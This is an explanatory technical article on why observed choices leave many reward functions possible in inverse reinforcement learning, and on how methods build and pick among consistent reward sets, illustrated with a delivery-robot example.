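# Choosing cautiously among reward functions that fit the same observed choices

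## Why observed choices leave many rewards possible

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. It represents those goals as a reward function, a rule that scores states, actions or outcomes, and an agent with that reward function tries to collect the highest total score. Engineers want reward functions because copied behaviour covers only the situations in which someone demonstrated it, whereas a reward function can in principle determine what a machine should do in a new one. But observed choices rarely determine a single reward function. Infinitely many may fit, and two that agree on everything observed can recommend different actions in a new situation. A machine that has to act there needs a way to choose among them, and according to *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers have no general consensus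 on how to do so. A body of research starts from this ambiguity and studies how cautious the choice should be and what is lost by being cautious.

The problem is usually modelled as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function. An MDP often also has a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the total reward it collects on average, and a policy is optimal if no other has a higher value. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the agent's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy.

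The learner observes behaviour mainly through demonstrations, which are records of someone doing the task, and comparisons, which are judgements that one course of action is better than another. For now, we assume that the person always chooses the best option by her own standards. Later, we consider people who make mistakes.

Many methods also assume that the reward is linear. The designer lists features of an outcome, such as the number of steps or whether the goal was reached. The reward is the sum of each feature count times a number called its feature weight. The learner then only has to find the weights.

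### A robot, two choices and two unknown weights

Take a delivery robot on a grid. Reaching the goal earns it 20 and every step costs 1, and the example treats both numbers as known. Two weights are unknown: g, for each grass cell the robot crosses, and u, for each cell of a terrain on which nobody has yet seen it travel. With no discounting, a route that reaches the goal is worth

20 − (steps) + g × (grass cells) + u × (unseen cells).

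The robot's owner first picks a 10-step route without grass over a 6-step route that crosses two grass cells. The route she picked is worth 20 − 10 = 10, and the other is worth 20 − 6 + 2g = 14 + 2g. If she picked the better one, then 10 ≥ 14 + 2g, so g is at most −2. She then picks a 6-step route with one grass cell, worth 14 + g, over a 12-step route without grass, worth 8. If she again picked the better one, then 14 + g ≥ 8, so g is at least −6. Avoiding a grass cell is therefore worth between two and six extra steps to her.

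None of the four routes crossed the unseen terrain, so her choices provide no information about u. The example assumes u is between −10 and 10.

### The reward that fits any behaviour

The oldest form of the ambiguity is also the most extreme. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, and named as a key issue what they called degeneracy: the set is large. Their condition takes only a few lines to derive, and Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, go through it step by step. Write r for the list of rewards, one per state. Write P_π for the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows the observed policy π, and P_a for the same table when it takes action a everywhere. The value of each state under π is its own reward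 plus the discounted value of what follows:

v = r + γP_π v, and therefore v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ r,

where I is the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it prescribes leads on average to next states at least as valuable as any other action would. Put the expression for v into that requirement and the result is

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r ≥ 0 for every action a.

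Each line of this is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Setting every reward to zero satisfies every inequality, because both sides become 0. All behaviours are then equally good, including the observed one.

More data of the same kind cannot rule out a reward of zero, because zero satisfies the inequalities in every environment. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an indifferent agent may do anything, including exactly what an agent with strong preferences would do. An algorithm that always recognised indifference would therefore mistake some agents with preferences for indifferent ones. For this reason, they require an algorithm to give the right answer only when the true reward is not constant.

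In the robot example, the known numbers rule out the zero reward. If all four weights were free, setting them all to 0 would make every route worth 0, and both of the owner's choices would be ties. Requiring that she strictly preferred what she picked would rule out the zero reward, but it would still allow the true reward scaled down to one millionth of its size.

### Changes that leave behaviour as it was

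That tiny reward fits the choices because multiplying every score by the same positive number changes no ranking. As Amin and Singh put it, an agent does not care whether its reward is in dollars or cents. If each step subtracted an unknown amount c from the robot's score instead of 1, the two choices would put g between −6c and −2c. The choices therefore limit the ratio of g to c, but not the size of either.

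Adding the same constant to the reward of every state can change which behaviour is optimal. Amin and Singh prove that it does not in their setting, where the agent acts forever with a discount, so every policy collects the same extra total. But many tasks end, and longer routes to the end collect the constant more times. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid world with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If a constant raises this to +1, the best policy is to avoid the goal forever.

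Worse, a common kind of data cannot reveal the shift. If people compare only stretches of behaviour of equal length, and judge each by its total reward, the constant adds the same amount to both totals and cancels. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose "dramatically" in their own experiments. The robot's owner avoids this problem because she compared whole routes of different lengths. If each step gained 1 instead of losing 1, her first choice would require g to be at most 2 and her second would require it to be at least 6, so no value of g would fit both.

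The third harmless change is potential shaping. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Without discounting, each intermediate potential along a route is added once and subtracted once, so the total reward changes by Φ(end) − Φ(start). With discounting and an endless run, the total changes by −Φ(start). In both cases, every policy from the same start gains or loses the same amount, provided that in the undiscounted case every policy eventually reaches an end state with potential 0. Suppose the goal on the owner's first map is 6 steps away and the start has potential −6. Both routes then gain 6, the comparison becomes 16 against 20 + 2g, and g is still at most −2.

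In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive linear rescaling may make the resulting policy suboptimal. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on the paper, which share its title, give an example. In 1998, two researchers trained a simulated bicycle with a bonus for riding towards a goal and no penalty for riding away from it. The bicycle rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the bonus on every lap. Potential-based shaping would have deducted the bonus as the bicycle rode away from the goal.

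Shaping adds no ambiguity in the robot example because a reward that scores only goals, steps and kinds of terrain cannot express a bonus that depends on position. A more flexible reward, such as a neural network that takes the robot's location as an input, can express such a bonus, so shaping makes the reward ambiguous again.

### Features that the choices never test

A comparison constrains only the weights of features whose counts differ between the two options. The owner's first pair of routes differed by four steps and two grass cells, and her second by six steps and one grass cell. None of these routes included unseen terrain, so any value of its weight, u, fits her choices.

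Choices can fail to reveal the value of a feature that is present in every option. All four routes reached the goal, so the goal's reward of 20 cancels from both inequalities. If that reward had not been known in advance, her choices would be compatible with a goal worth 200 or a goal worth nothing, because she chose only among routes that delivered the parcel.

Amin and Singh call the ambiguity from the zero reward and from changes of scale or offset "representational" unidentifiability, and regard it as mostly superficial. They call unidentifiability "experimental" when the experiment was too poor to distinguish two rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. They show that a learner can remove the experimental kind with a small number of well-chosen environments, if it can choose where it watches the agent. They are right to draw this distinction, but which ambiguities are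 superficial depends on the setting. An added constant is superficial in an endless task but serious in a task that ends, such as a delivery.

### Which ambiguity changes a decision

A way of drawing the line that works in any setting comes from Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They start from the use to which someone will put the reward. Let data(R) stand for everything a data source would yield if R were the true reward, and task(R) for the answer the application needs, say the optimal policy in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

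data(R₁) = data(R₂) implies task(R₁) = task(R₂).

If two reward functions fit the data equally well but imply different solutions to the task, the learner can fit the data perfectly and still get the task wrong. Whether an ambiguity matters therefore depends on both the data source and the application, and a reward that is too underdetermined for one purpose may be good enough for another.

Skalse and colleagues then work out, for many data sources, exactly which changes to the reward would be undetectable even with unlimited data. Someone who watches an optimal policy that sometimes takes each of the optimal actions learns the reward only up to changes that preserve the set of optimal actions. Potential shaping accounts for only a small part of these changes. A user who just wants an optimal policy in the same environment can tolerate exactly these changes, and most of the data sources Skalse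 and colleagues study are enough for that purpose.

The exception is comparisons made without error, which show the order of outcomes but not the distances between them. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns either a prize or −10, with equal chances. Anyone comparing the three outcomes will rank the prize first, the safe result second and the loss last, whether the prize is 11 or 9. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11, when its average value is 0.5 rather than −0.5. Comparisons with the right sort of random error are more informative here, because how often a person errs shows how close in value she finds the options.

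This reassurance holds for a fixed environment but mostly disappears when the reward is used in a different one. Suppose a robot climbing a slippery ramp ends up at the top or the bottom with equal probability, and the true reward is 2 for either. A reward of 4 for the top and 0 for the bottom has the same average, and so does a reward of −100 for the top and 104 for the bottom, so no demonstration of optimal behaviour on the slippery ramp can distinguish the three. If the ramp is then dried so that the robot always reaches the top, the climb is worth 2, 4 and −100 respectively under the three rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones, a reward that fits the old data can assign any average score to an action. The result depends on letting the reward vary with where an action leads, and it doesn't apply if rewards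 depend only on states and actions.

Later work has confirmed the problem and found conditions under which it goes away. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) restates that even infinite data is generally not enough to recover the full reward, and extends this to games with several agents. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites recent results showing that demonstrations in as few as two environments can resolve the ambiguity if the environments' transitions differ enough and the demonstrator follows a particular model of partly random behaviour. These results would not help the robot's owner if her second environment also lacked the unseen terrain.

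### The new map

The robot now gets a new map and four plans. Plan P takes 8 steps and crosses one unseen cell, so it is worth 20 − 8 + u = 12 + u. Plan Q takes 10 steps and crosses one grass cell, so it is worth 10 + g. Plan R takes 14 steps, all on plain ground, so it is worth 6. The robot can also stay put, which ends the task at once and earns 0.

With g between −6 and −2 and u between −10 and 10, plan P can be worth anything from 2 to 22 and plan Q anything from 4 to 8. Each row of the following table gives a pair of weights that fits both of the owner's choices.

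| g | u | P | Q | R | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 6 | P, Q, R |
| −6 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 6 | P, R, Q |
| −2 | −5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | Q, P, R |
| −2 | −10 | 2 | 8 | 6 | Q, R, P |
| −6 | −7 | 5 | 4 | 6 | R, P, Q |
| −6 | −10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | R, Q, P |

The owner's choices fit all six possible rankings of plans P, Q and R, and each plan is the best one under some reward that fits. Staying put always ranks last, but this partly depends on the assumption that u is never below −10, which her choices do not establish. If u were below −12, plan P would be worse than staying put.

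She could settle g more easily than u. Q beats R exactly when g is above −4. One more choice on familiar ground, between 6 steps with one grass cell and 10 steps without grass, would show whether her g is above or below −4, and enough choices of this sort would narrow g to any precision. Plan P depends on u, which could still be anywhere between −10 and 10 however many routes over grass and plain ground she compared.

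## Building the set of rewards that fit the data

Each of the owner's two choices put one inequality on the unknown weights. In larger problems, the learner likewise turns every observation into a constraint. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the consistent set, which much of the literature calls the feasible reward set. The form of each constraint depends on the kind of observation and on what the learner assumes about the person being observed.

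### From observations to constraints

The constraints are simplest when a policy's value is linear in the reward. A policy's occupancy d makes it possible to write the value this way. It lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later actions discounted by the same factor γ as later rewards and the entries scaled to add up to 1. If r lists the reward for each action in each state, then r·d, the sum of each reward times its frequency, equals the policy's value multiplied by 1 − γ.

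If an expert with occupancy d_E is optimal, then

r·d_E ≥ r·d for every d that some policy can produce.

That is one inequality for every possible policy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replace them with a much shorter list from linear programming. Introduce an unknown number v(s) for each state and require

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state s and action a.

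Any v that satisfies these inequalities is at least as high as the best value attainable from each state. The expert is optimal exactly when some such v leaves no gap between this ceiling and what she actually earns:

(1 − γ) μ·v = r·d_E,

where μ lists the probabilities of the starting states. The number of constraints now grows with the number of state–action pairs instead of the number of policies.

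A second description of the same kind of set shows how to generate its members. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the result that a reward fits an optimal expert exactly when, at each step h, it has the form

r_h(s,a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(s′)] − A_h(s,a).

Here V is any function of state and step that equals zero after the last step. The two V terms are potential shaping, averaged over next states. A is the loss from deviating once from the expert's behaviour. It is zero for actions she takes and can be any non-negative number for actions she avoids. So the data leave one free number for every state and step, plus another for every action the expert avoided there.

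An expert who falls short of the optimum by at most t needs only a small change. The equation for the gap becomes an inequality:

(1 − γ) μ·v − r·d_E ≤ t.

If the robot's owner could misjudge each choice by up to t points, for instance, g could lie between −6 − t and −2 + t/2, instead of between −6 and −2. The allowance t is in units of reward, so it is meaningful only if the rewards have a fixed scale. Otherwise, shrinking any reward far enough would bring every policy within t of optimal. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1.

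For an error-free comparison in which someone prefers A to B, write φ for the feature counts of an outcome. The constraint on the weights is

w·(φ_A − φ_B) ≥ 0,

and if she prefers A by at least some margin, the margin replaces the zero.

Noisy comparisons need a model of error. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

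Every answer now has some probability under every reward, so no single answer rules anything out. Frequencies do. Rearranging the formula gives

r(A) − r(B) = ln(q / (1 − q)),

and the right-hand side is called the log odds. If people choose A in 75% of a very large number of comparisons, A is worth ln 3, or about 1.1, more than B. If the learner knows only that the rate lies between 70% and 80%, the difference lies between 0.85 and 1.39, which amounts to two linear inequalities. Another option is to keep every reward whose log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to all the recorded answers, comes within a chosen distance c of the maximum:

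L(r) ≥ max L − c.

All of these constraints define convex sets, so any weighted average of two rewards that fit will also fit. The intersection of convex sets is also convex, so the learner can combine demonstrations and comparisons without losing this property. When all the constraints are linear, finding the lowest value that a given policy can have over the consistent set is a linear programme, which standard methods solve in polynomial time. Without convexity, a search for the worst case can stop at a reward that is only locally the worst.

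Some natural-looking requirements make the set of rewards non-convex. If the designer fixes the scale by giving the weight vector length 1, the rewards lie on the surface of a ball, and the average of two different ones lies inside it. The same problem arises if she requires every action to be either exactly as good as the expert's or worse by at least β. If an action ties with the expert's under one reward and is worse by β under another, it is worse by β/2 under their average, which violates the requirement. With neural networks, the set may be convex in the rewards but not in the parameters that training adjusts. In that case, Kim and colleagues use penalties instead of strict constraints, so the trained reward may violate some of the constraints.

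### Estimating the set from samples

The formulas take the expert's policy and the transition probabilities as given. In practice the learner usually has to estimate both, and it ends up with an estimated set R̂ instead of the true set R. Metelli and colleagues measure the error by the Hausdorff distance,

max { sup over r in R of dist(r, R̂), sup over r̂ in R̂ of dist(r̂, R) },

where the distance between two rewards is their largest difference at any state, action and step. An error of ε means that every reward in either set has a counterpart in the other set about ε away or closer. Both directions matter, because an estimate can leave out rewards that fit or include rewards that do not.

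Metelli and colleagues let the learner request a sample at any state, action and step. With S states, A actions and H steps, they prove that guaranteeing an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ takes, in the worst case, a number of samples of at least the order of

(H³SA / ε²) × (ln(1/δ) + S).

Sampling every combination equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Halving the error therefore requires about four times as many samples, and doubling the length of the task requires about eight times as many, or four times if the transition probabilities stay the same from step to step. The extra S inside the brackets comes from requiring accuracy for all the rewards in the set at once. The expert's exact action frequencies matter little here because an optimal agent randomises only between equally good actions, so the learner just needs to know which actions she ever takes.

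This guarantee applies to rewards that can vary freely with state, action and step. Engineers often restrict them, and Metelli and colleagues show that with a restriction, a tiny error in the estimated transition probabilities can greatly change the set of rewards that fit. In one of their examples, the expert picks an action that leads to a good state with probability slightly above one half and otherwise to a bad state. The alternative leads to each with probability exactly one half. If rewards depend only on the state, her choice implies that the good state is worth at least as much as the bad one. If the learner estimates the first probability as slightly below one half, the same choice implies the reverse. The two sets are then at least 1 apart, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1, however small the error. Metelli and colleagues argue that no one can recover such restricted sets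 efficiently by estimating the transition model, but that state-only rewards may still be learnable in other ways.

### When nobody can collect more data

Most applications start from a fixed dataset, and some actions may never occur in it. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *Offline Inverse RL*, study this case with one dataset from the expert and another from a policy that may explore more widely. They first relax the definition of a fit so that a reward only has to make the expert's behaviour optimal from the start of the task. What she would do in states she never reaches doesn't matter.

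Missing transitions remain a problem. Suppose an expert always turns left at a fork, and nobody in the data turns right. A candidate reward that gives 5 to the room on the left fits this choice if the right turn leads to a room worth 3, but not if it leads to one worth 8. More data from the same people won't settle where the right turn leads.

Lazzati and colleagues therefore replace the single set with an inner and an outer set. The inner set contains the rewards that fit under every transition model compatible with the data, and the outer set contains those that fit under at least one. The candidate in the fork example belongs only to the outer set. The true consistent set always lies between the two, and they prove that no tighter bounds can be learned from the same data. The inner set is never empty, since a reward of 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others always fits. The outer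 set is a union of convex sets and may not be convex, but their algorithm can check in polynomial time whether a reward belongs to its estimate of either set.

With finite data, the transition probabilities are uncertain even for actions that do appear. A plain estimate of the inner set may then include rewards that don't fit, and a plain estimate of the outer set may leave out rewards that do. Lazzati and colleagues' second algorithm, PIRLO, considers every transition model within a margin of error. It removes a reward from the inner set if any of these models casts doubt on it, and adds a reward to the outer set if any of them might support it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

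inner estimate ⊆ true set ⊆ outer estimate.

This pessimism about the boundary concerns which rewards count as fitting, whereas the pessimism of a cautious policy concerns how badly the policy could do under those rewards. An agent that plans for the worst case needs the outer estimate, because the inner one may leave out the true reward. Someone who wants a reward that certainly makes the expert's behaviour optimal should pick from the inner estimate. An empty inner set and an outer set of all rewards would satisfy the guarantee trivially, so Lazzati and colleagues also require both estimates to be accurate. PIRLO needs more samples than their simpler algorithm to achieve this.

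### Demonstrators who are not optimal

Expert data may be unavailable for a different reason: nobody in the dataset is an expert. Kim and colleagues take several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared upper bound t_k on how far she falls short of the optimum, and intersect the sets that result:

(1 − γ) μ·v − r·d_k ≤ t_k for every demonstrator k,

together with the earlier inequalities on v. They assume that the declared bounds are honest, in the sense that none of them excludes a reward they want to recover.

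A new demonstrator can shrink this set or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it. Suppose earlier demonstrators visited Z state–action pairs in total, and the new one spends a share α of her time outside these. Kim and colleagues prove that she removes some rewards if her declared shortfall is below α/Z. One example is the reward that equals 1/Z on each pair already visited and 0 elsewhere. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under it, but the new one falls short by α/Z, which is more than she declared, so this reward is removed. If she spends 30% of her time outside the visited pairs and Z is 60, her declared shortfall has to be below 0.005. The threshold is this small because the rewards add up to 1 over all pairs.

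The two main guarantees limit how badly the truly optimal policy can do under any reward left in the set. One applies when a mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally, and the limit is then the distance between the mixture's occupancy and the optimal one, plus the mixture's average declared shortfall. The other applies even if no demonstrator is near the optimum, but every seriously wrong reward must violate some demonstrator's constraint. This works only if that demonstrator's declared bound is nearly exact, because a loose bound lets wrong rewards through. A bound that is too tight can also remove the true reward.

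Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that serve as shortcuts. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the learned reward. In the harder test, each demonstrator knew only one portal, so adding people increased coverage without increasing anyone's skill. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that treats behaviour as partly random and fits a single reward, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so that the twentieth was optimal, the shortfall reached 0.002 with the new method and 0.330 with the standard one.

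They also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score answers to arithmetic problems that require calls to five tools. Each of the five demonstrators called one tool correctly and the rest incorrectly. The learned score was higher for the optimal answer than for a nearly correct one in 70% of cases on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method and 50% for a score that treats all answers alike.

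These experiments support the idea that people with complementary gaps can together reveal what none of them knows. They are less informative about the set itself, because each one evaluates a single reward that a further rule picked from the set. Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies every constraint no matter how many demonstrators there are. The declared bounds are also hard to supply. When nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest treating them as settings to tune, but then the true reward is no longer guaranteed to be in the set.

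### A wrong model of the chooser

A cautious policy guards against poor outcomes under the rewards in the consistent set. If the set leaves out the true reward, the policy may do far worse than its worst case over the set, and caution in later steps cannot restore the missing reward. The most likely cause of the omission is a false assumption about how people's choices relate to what they want.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much error of this kind the standard models tolerate. Let f(R) be the behaviour that the learner expects from someone with reward R, and g(R) the behaviour that such a person really shows. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward R̂ for which

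f(R̂) = g(R).

The model f is robust to the error if every such R̂ is equivalent to R for the intended purpose, for example because R̂ and R have the same optimal policies.

The assumption that people act optimally is not robust to any error in this sense. The Boltzmann model is more robust. It assumes that people choose an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably they pick better actions. If the learner only wants the optimal policies, the model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If the learner wants to rank all policies correctly, the model is robust only to a wrong β. For the same goal, the maximum causal entropy model, in which people trade reward against keeping their behaviour random, is robust only to a wrong weight on randomness.

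None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor, even one that is only slightly wrong. Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of γ₁ and the true one is γ₂. Shaping terms built with γ₁ leave the expected behaviour unchanged, so the learner may add any of them to its reward. But

γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is harmless under the true discount factor, but the last term is a real reward for reaching s′. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98 and a potential of 1,000, that term adds 10 points, and the data don't limit the size of the potential. Skalse and Abate prove that the resulting error can reach 0.5 on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 is the distance between a reward and its exact opposite. They prove the same for a wrong transition model.

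These are worst-case results over all possible rewards, but the delivery robot's reward, for example, cannot contain a large hidden potential. Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in the observed behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but they acknowledge that their proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. The discount factor is a more realistic worry. Researchers often choose it fairly arbitrarily, and much behavioural research suggests that people do not discount by a constant factor.

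### Limited attention

Comparisons have a problem of their own. People may choose between two answers at nearly equal rates because the answers are about equally good, or because the difference is large but hard to notice. Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a small difference in reward. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates them by writing the log odds of a choice as

ℓ = η + βΔ,

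where Δ is the difference in reward that the person would see after careful thought, β is the attention the comparison receives, and η is a default such as a preference for a familiar format. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, the fitted reward is just the true one rescaled. If attention varies from pair to pair, the fitted ranking can be wrong.

Xing's example has three items, A, B and C, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. There are no defaults, and ε is a small positive number.

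| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log odds for the better item | Share choosing it if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 52.5% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 62.2% |

The majority picks the better item in all three pairs. For small log odds and equal numbers of comparisons, fitting Bradley–Terry amounts to choosing scores whose differences come as close as possible to the log odds in squared error. With C's score fixed at 0, the two conditions for the minimum are

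2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε,

so r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3. The fitted reward ranks B first, although A is the best item and beats B head to head. B owes its high score to its clear win over C, a comparison that people happened to find easy. More answers of the same kind only make the learner surer of the wrong ranking, and Xing finds the same reversal at ε = 0.4, where the approximation is no longer needed.

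Whether the consistent set ends up empty depends on how the learner built it. If the learner requires score differences to match the log odds, the set is eventually empty, because A's lead over B plus B's lead over C should equal A's lead over C, but ε + 5ε does not equal ε. The designer can run this check on any loop of comparisons, and a failure at least shows that the model is wrong. If the learner instead keeps every reward whose likelihood is close to the maximum, the set is never empty, but with enough data it contains only rewards that put B above A. A cautious choice from that set would guard against the wrong possibilities.

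The cruder method of using only the three majorities, as if they were error-free comparisons, does better here because it keeps every reward that ranks A above B above C, including the true one. Xing proves that, without defaults, any reward that agrees with every majority can explain the answers perfectly under some pattern of attention. The majorities are therefore all that a learner who knows nothing about attention can safely use, but the resulting set is larger and has no information about how much better one item is than another.

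Defaults remove even that protection, because a default such as a general liking for short answers can reverse a majority. If it adds a fixed bonus to each short answer, it also passes the loop check. Xing proves that if both attention and defaults are unknown, any reward can explain any set of choices. Using a larger reward model or collecting more choices doesn't change this without a further assumption about the people who made them.

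Xing looked for the effect in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. In 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models, inconsistency around loops made up 4.2% of the variation in log odds, against 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). So a single score per model doesn't fully explain the votes. But the misfit is small, and it weakens when ties count as half a win for each side. Xing also points out that pooling different people and prompts could produce it, so we can't conclude from these votes that attention is the cause.

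A second dataset suggests how a learner might tell hidden differences from small ones. Twenty-five people made 31,854 comparisons between two tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle, so the true difference was known each time. How strongly a given difference affected choices varied sixfold between people. A single choice gave almost no information about the size of the difference, but response time did give some. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. This may not hold for essays or plans, where a quick answer may mean that the reader missed the flaw.

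## Picking one reward by a fixed rule

An ordinary planner needs a single reward. The simplest way to get one is a tie-break rule, which picks one reward from the consistent set by a fixed criterion, without new data. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the criteria behind the most popular algorithms "rather arbitrary". Some algorithms follow a heuristic, and others return whichever reward the optimisation happens to reach.

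Picking one reward by a fixed rule does no harm if every consistent reward leads to the same decision, but otherwise it can do a lot of harm. Lazzati and Metelli prove that there are tasks of H steps, with at most 1 point per step, in which a consistent reward leads to a policy that earns H points less than the best one. A better choice of reward, which might not be consistent, would have lost nothing. In the robot example, an arbitrary pick can lose 18 points. The weights g = −2 and u = −5 fit the owner's choices and make Q the best plan, but if the true weights are g = −6 and u = 10, Q is worth 4 and P is worth 22.

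### The largest margin

Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats its alternatives by the most. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presents this as a natural heuristic for removing degeneracy, and Zhu and colleagues set out the whole optimisation problem. For each action a that the expert did not take, let m_a be the left-hand side of their optimality condition:

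m_a = (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ r.

The entry m_a(s) is the lead of the expert's action over a in state s. The rule is then to

maximise Σ_s min_a m_a(s) − λ Σ_s |r(s)|

subject to m_a(s) ≥ 0 for every s and a, and −r_max ≤ r(s) ≤ r_max for every s.

The first sum adds up, over all states, how much better the expert's action is than the next-best one. The second sum measures the size of the reward, and λ sets how heavily that size is penalised. The first constraint keeps the reward in the consistent set, and the second keeps it bounded. Replacing each minimum with a new variable that may not exceed any of the m_a(s), and each absolute value with a variable that is at least as large as both r(s) and −r(s), turns this into a linear programme.

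The margin term is meant to avoid the zero reward, under which every margin is zero. The size penalty favours simple explanations, because penalising absolute values tends to set many entries to exactly zero. But doubling a reward doubles both its margins and its size, so the two terms grow together. If any consistent reward has a summed margin greater than λ times its size, the solution grows until some entry reaches r_max. Otherwise, the zero reward is optimal again. Zhu and colleagues derive a threshold for λ at or above which this happens, and suggest setting λ just below it to find the simplest reward that still explains something. They also point out that r_max affects only the scale of the answer, not which entries are zero.

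In the robot example, the owner's first choice has a margin of 10 − (14 + 2g) = −4 − 2g, and her second has a margin of (14 + g) − 8 = 6 + g. The margins sum to 2 − g, which is largest at g = −6. Under that weight, her first choice wins by 8 points and her second is a tie. Maximising the sum can therefore explain a choice by supposing that she was indifferent, which is odd. If the rule maximised the smaller of the two margins instead, g would be −10/3 and both choices would win by 8/3.

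The size penalty also affects which reward the rule picks. Subtracting λ(|g| + |u|) from the summed margin leaves g at −6 when λ is below 1 but moves it to −2 when λ is above 1, which reverses the order of Q and R. The unseen terrain appears in neither margin, so any positive λ sets u to 0, and the robot takes plan P.

Zhu and colleagues tested the rule on a 16 × 16 grid with a known reward. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one (1 would mean they were proportional), and the best action under it matched the original policy in 94% of cells. The constraints make the original policy optimal under the recovered reward, so the remaining 6% are probably ties, like the robot owner's second choice. They learned and checked the reward on the same grid, so the test does not show how it would perform elsewhere.

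### Maximum entropy

Margins cause trouble if the person sometimes errs, because no reward may then make her behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the average feature counts of the routes people took. If the reward is linear, any behaviour with the same average counts earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. Many probability distributions over routes have those averages, so Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability as evenly as the averages allow. Its form is

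P(route) = exp(w·φ) / Z,

where φ lists the route's feature counts and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and better routes are exponentially more likely.

The principle resolves an ambiguity about behaviour, but it can leave the ambiguity about rewards untouched. To fit the weights, the learner repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that makes the observed routes more probable. For each weight, that direction is

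gradient = average count in the observed routes − average count the model expects.

If a feature appears on none of the routes available in the training environment, both terms are zero, so the gradient is zero at every step and the feature's weight keeps its starting value. The goal's weight doesn't change either, because the goal appears exactly once on every route. If people could have crossed a feature but avoided it, training pushes its weight down, because the model gives some probability to routes that cross it.

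Suppose the learner fits this model to the owner's two choices, treating each as a choice between two routes. The gradient for g is zero at about g = −3.6, which is well inside the consistent set. The gradient for u is always zero, so training leaves u at its starting value. The robot takes plan P if u starts at 0 and plan Q if u starts below about −5.6. The route therefore depends on a starting value that a programmer may have picked without thinking about terrain.

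A penalty on the size of the weights pulls u to zero whatever its starting value. Ziebart and colleagues note one justification for such a penalty, which is that allowing for sampling error in the feature counts has the same effect as penalising the absolute values of the weights. But this error concerns the roads that people could have used, so it is no evidence that an unfamiliar kind of road is harmless.

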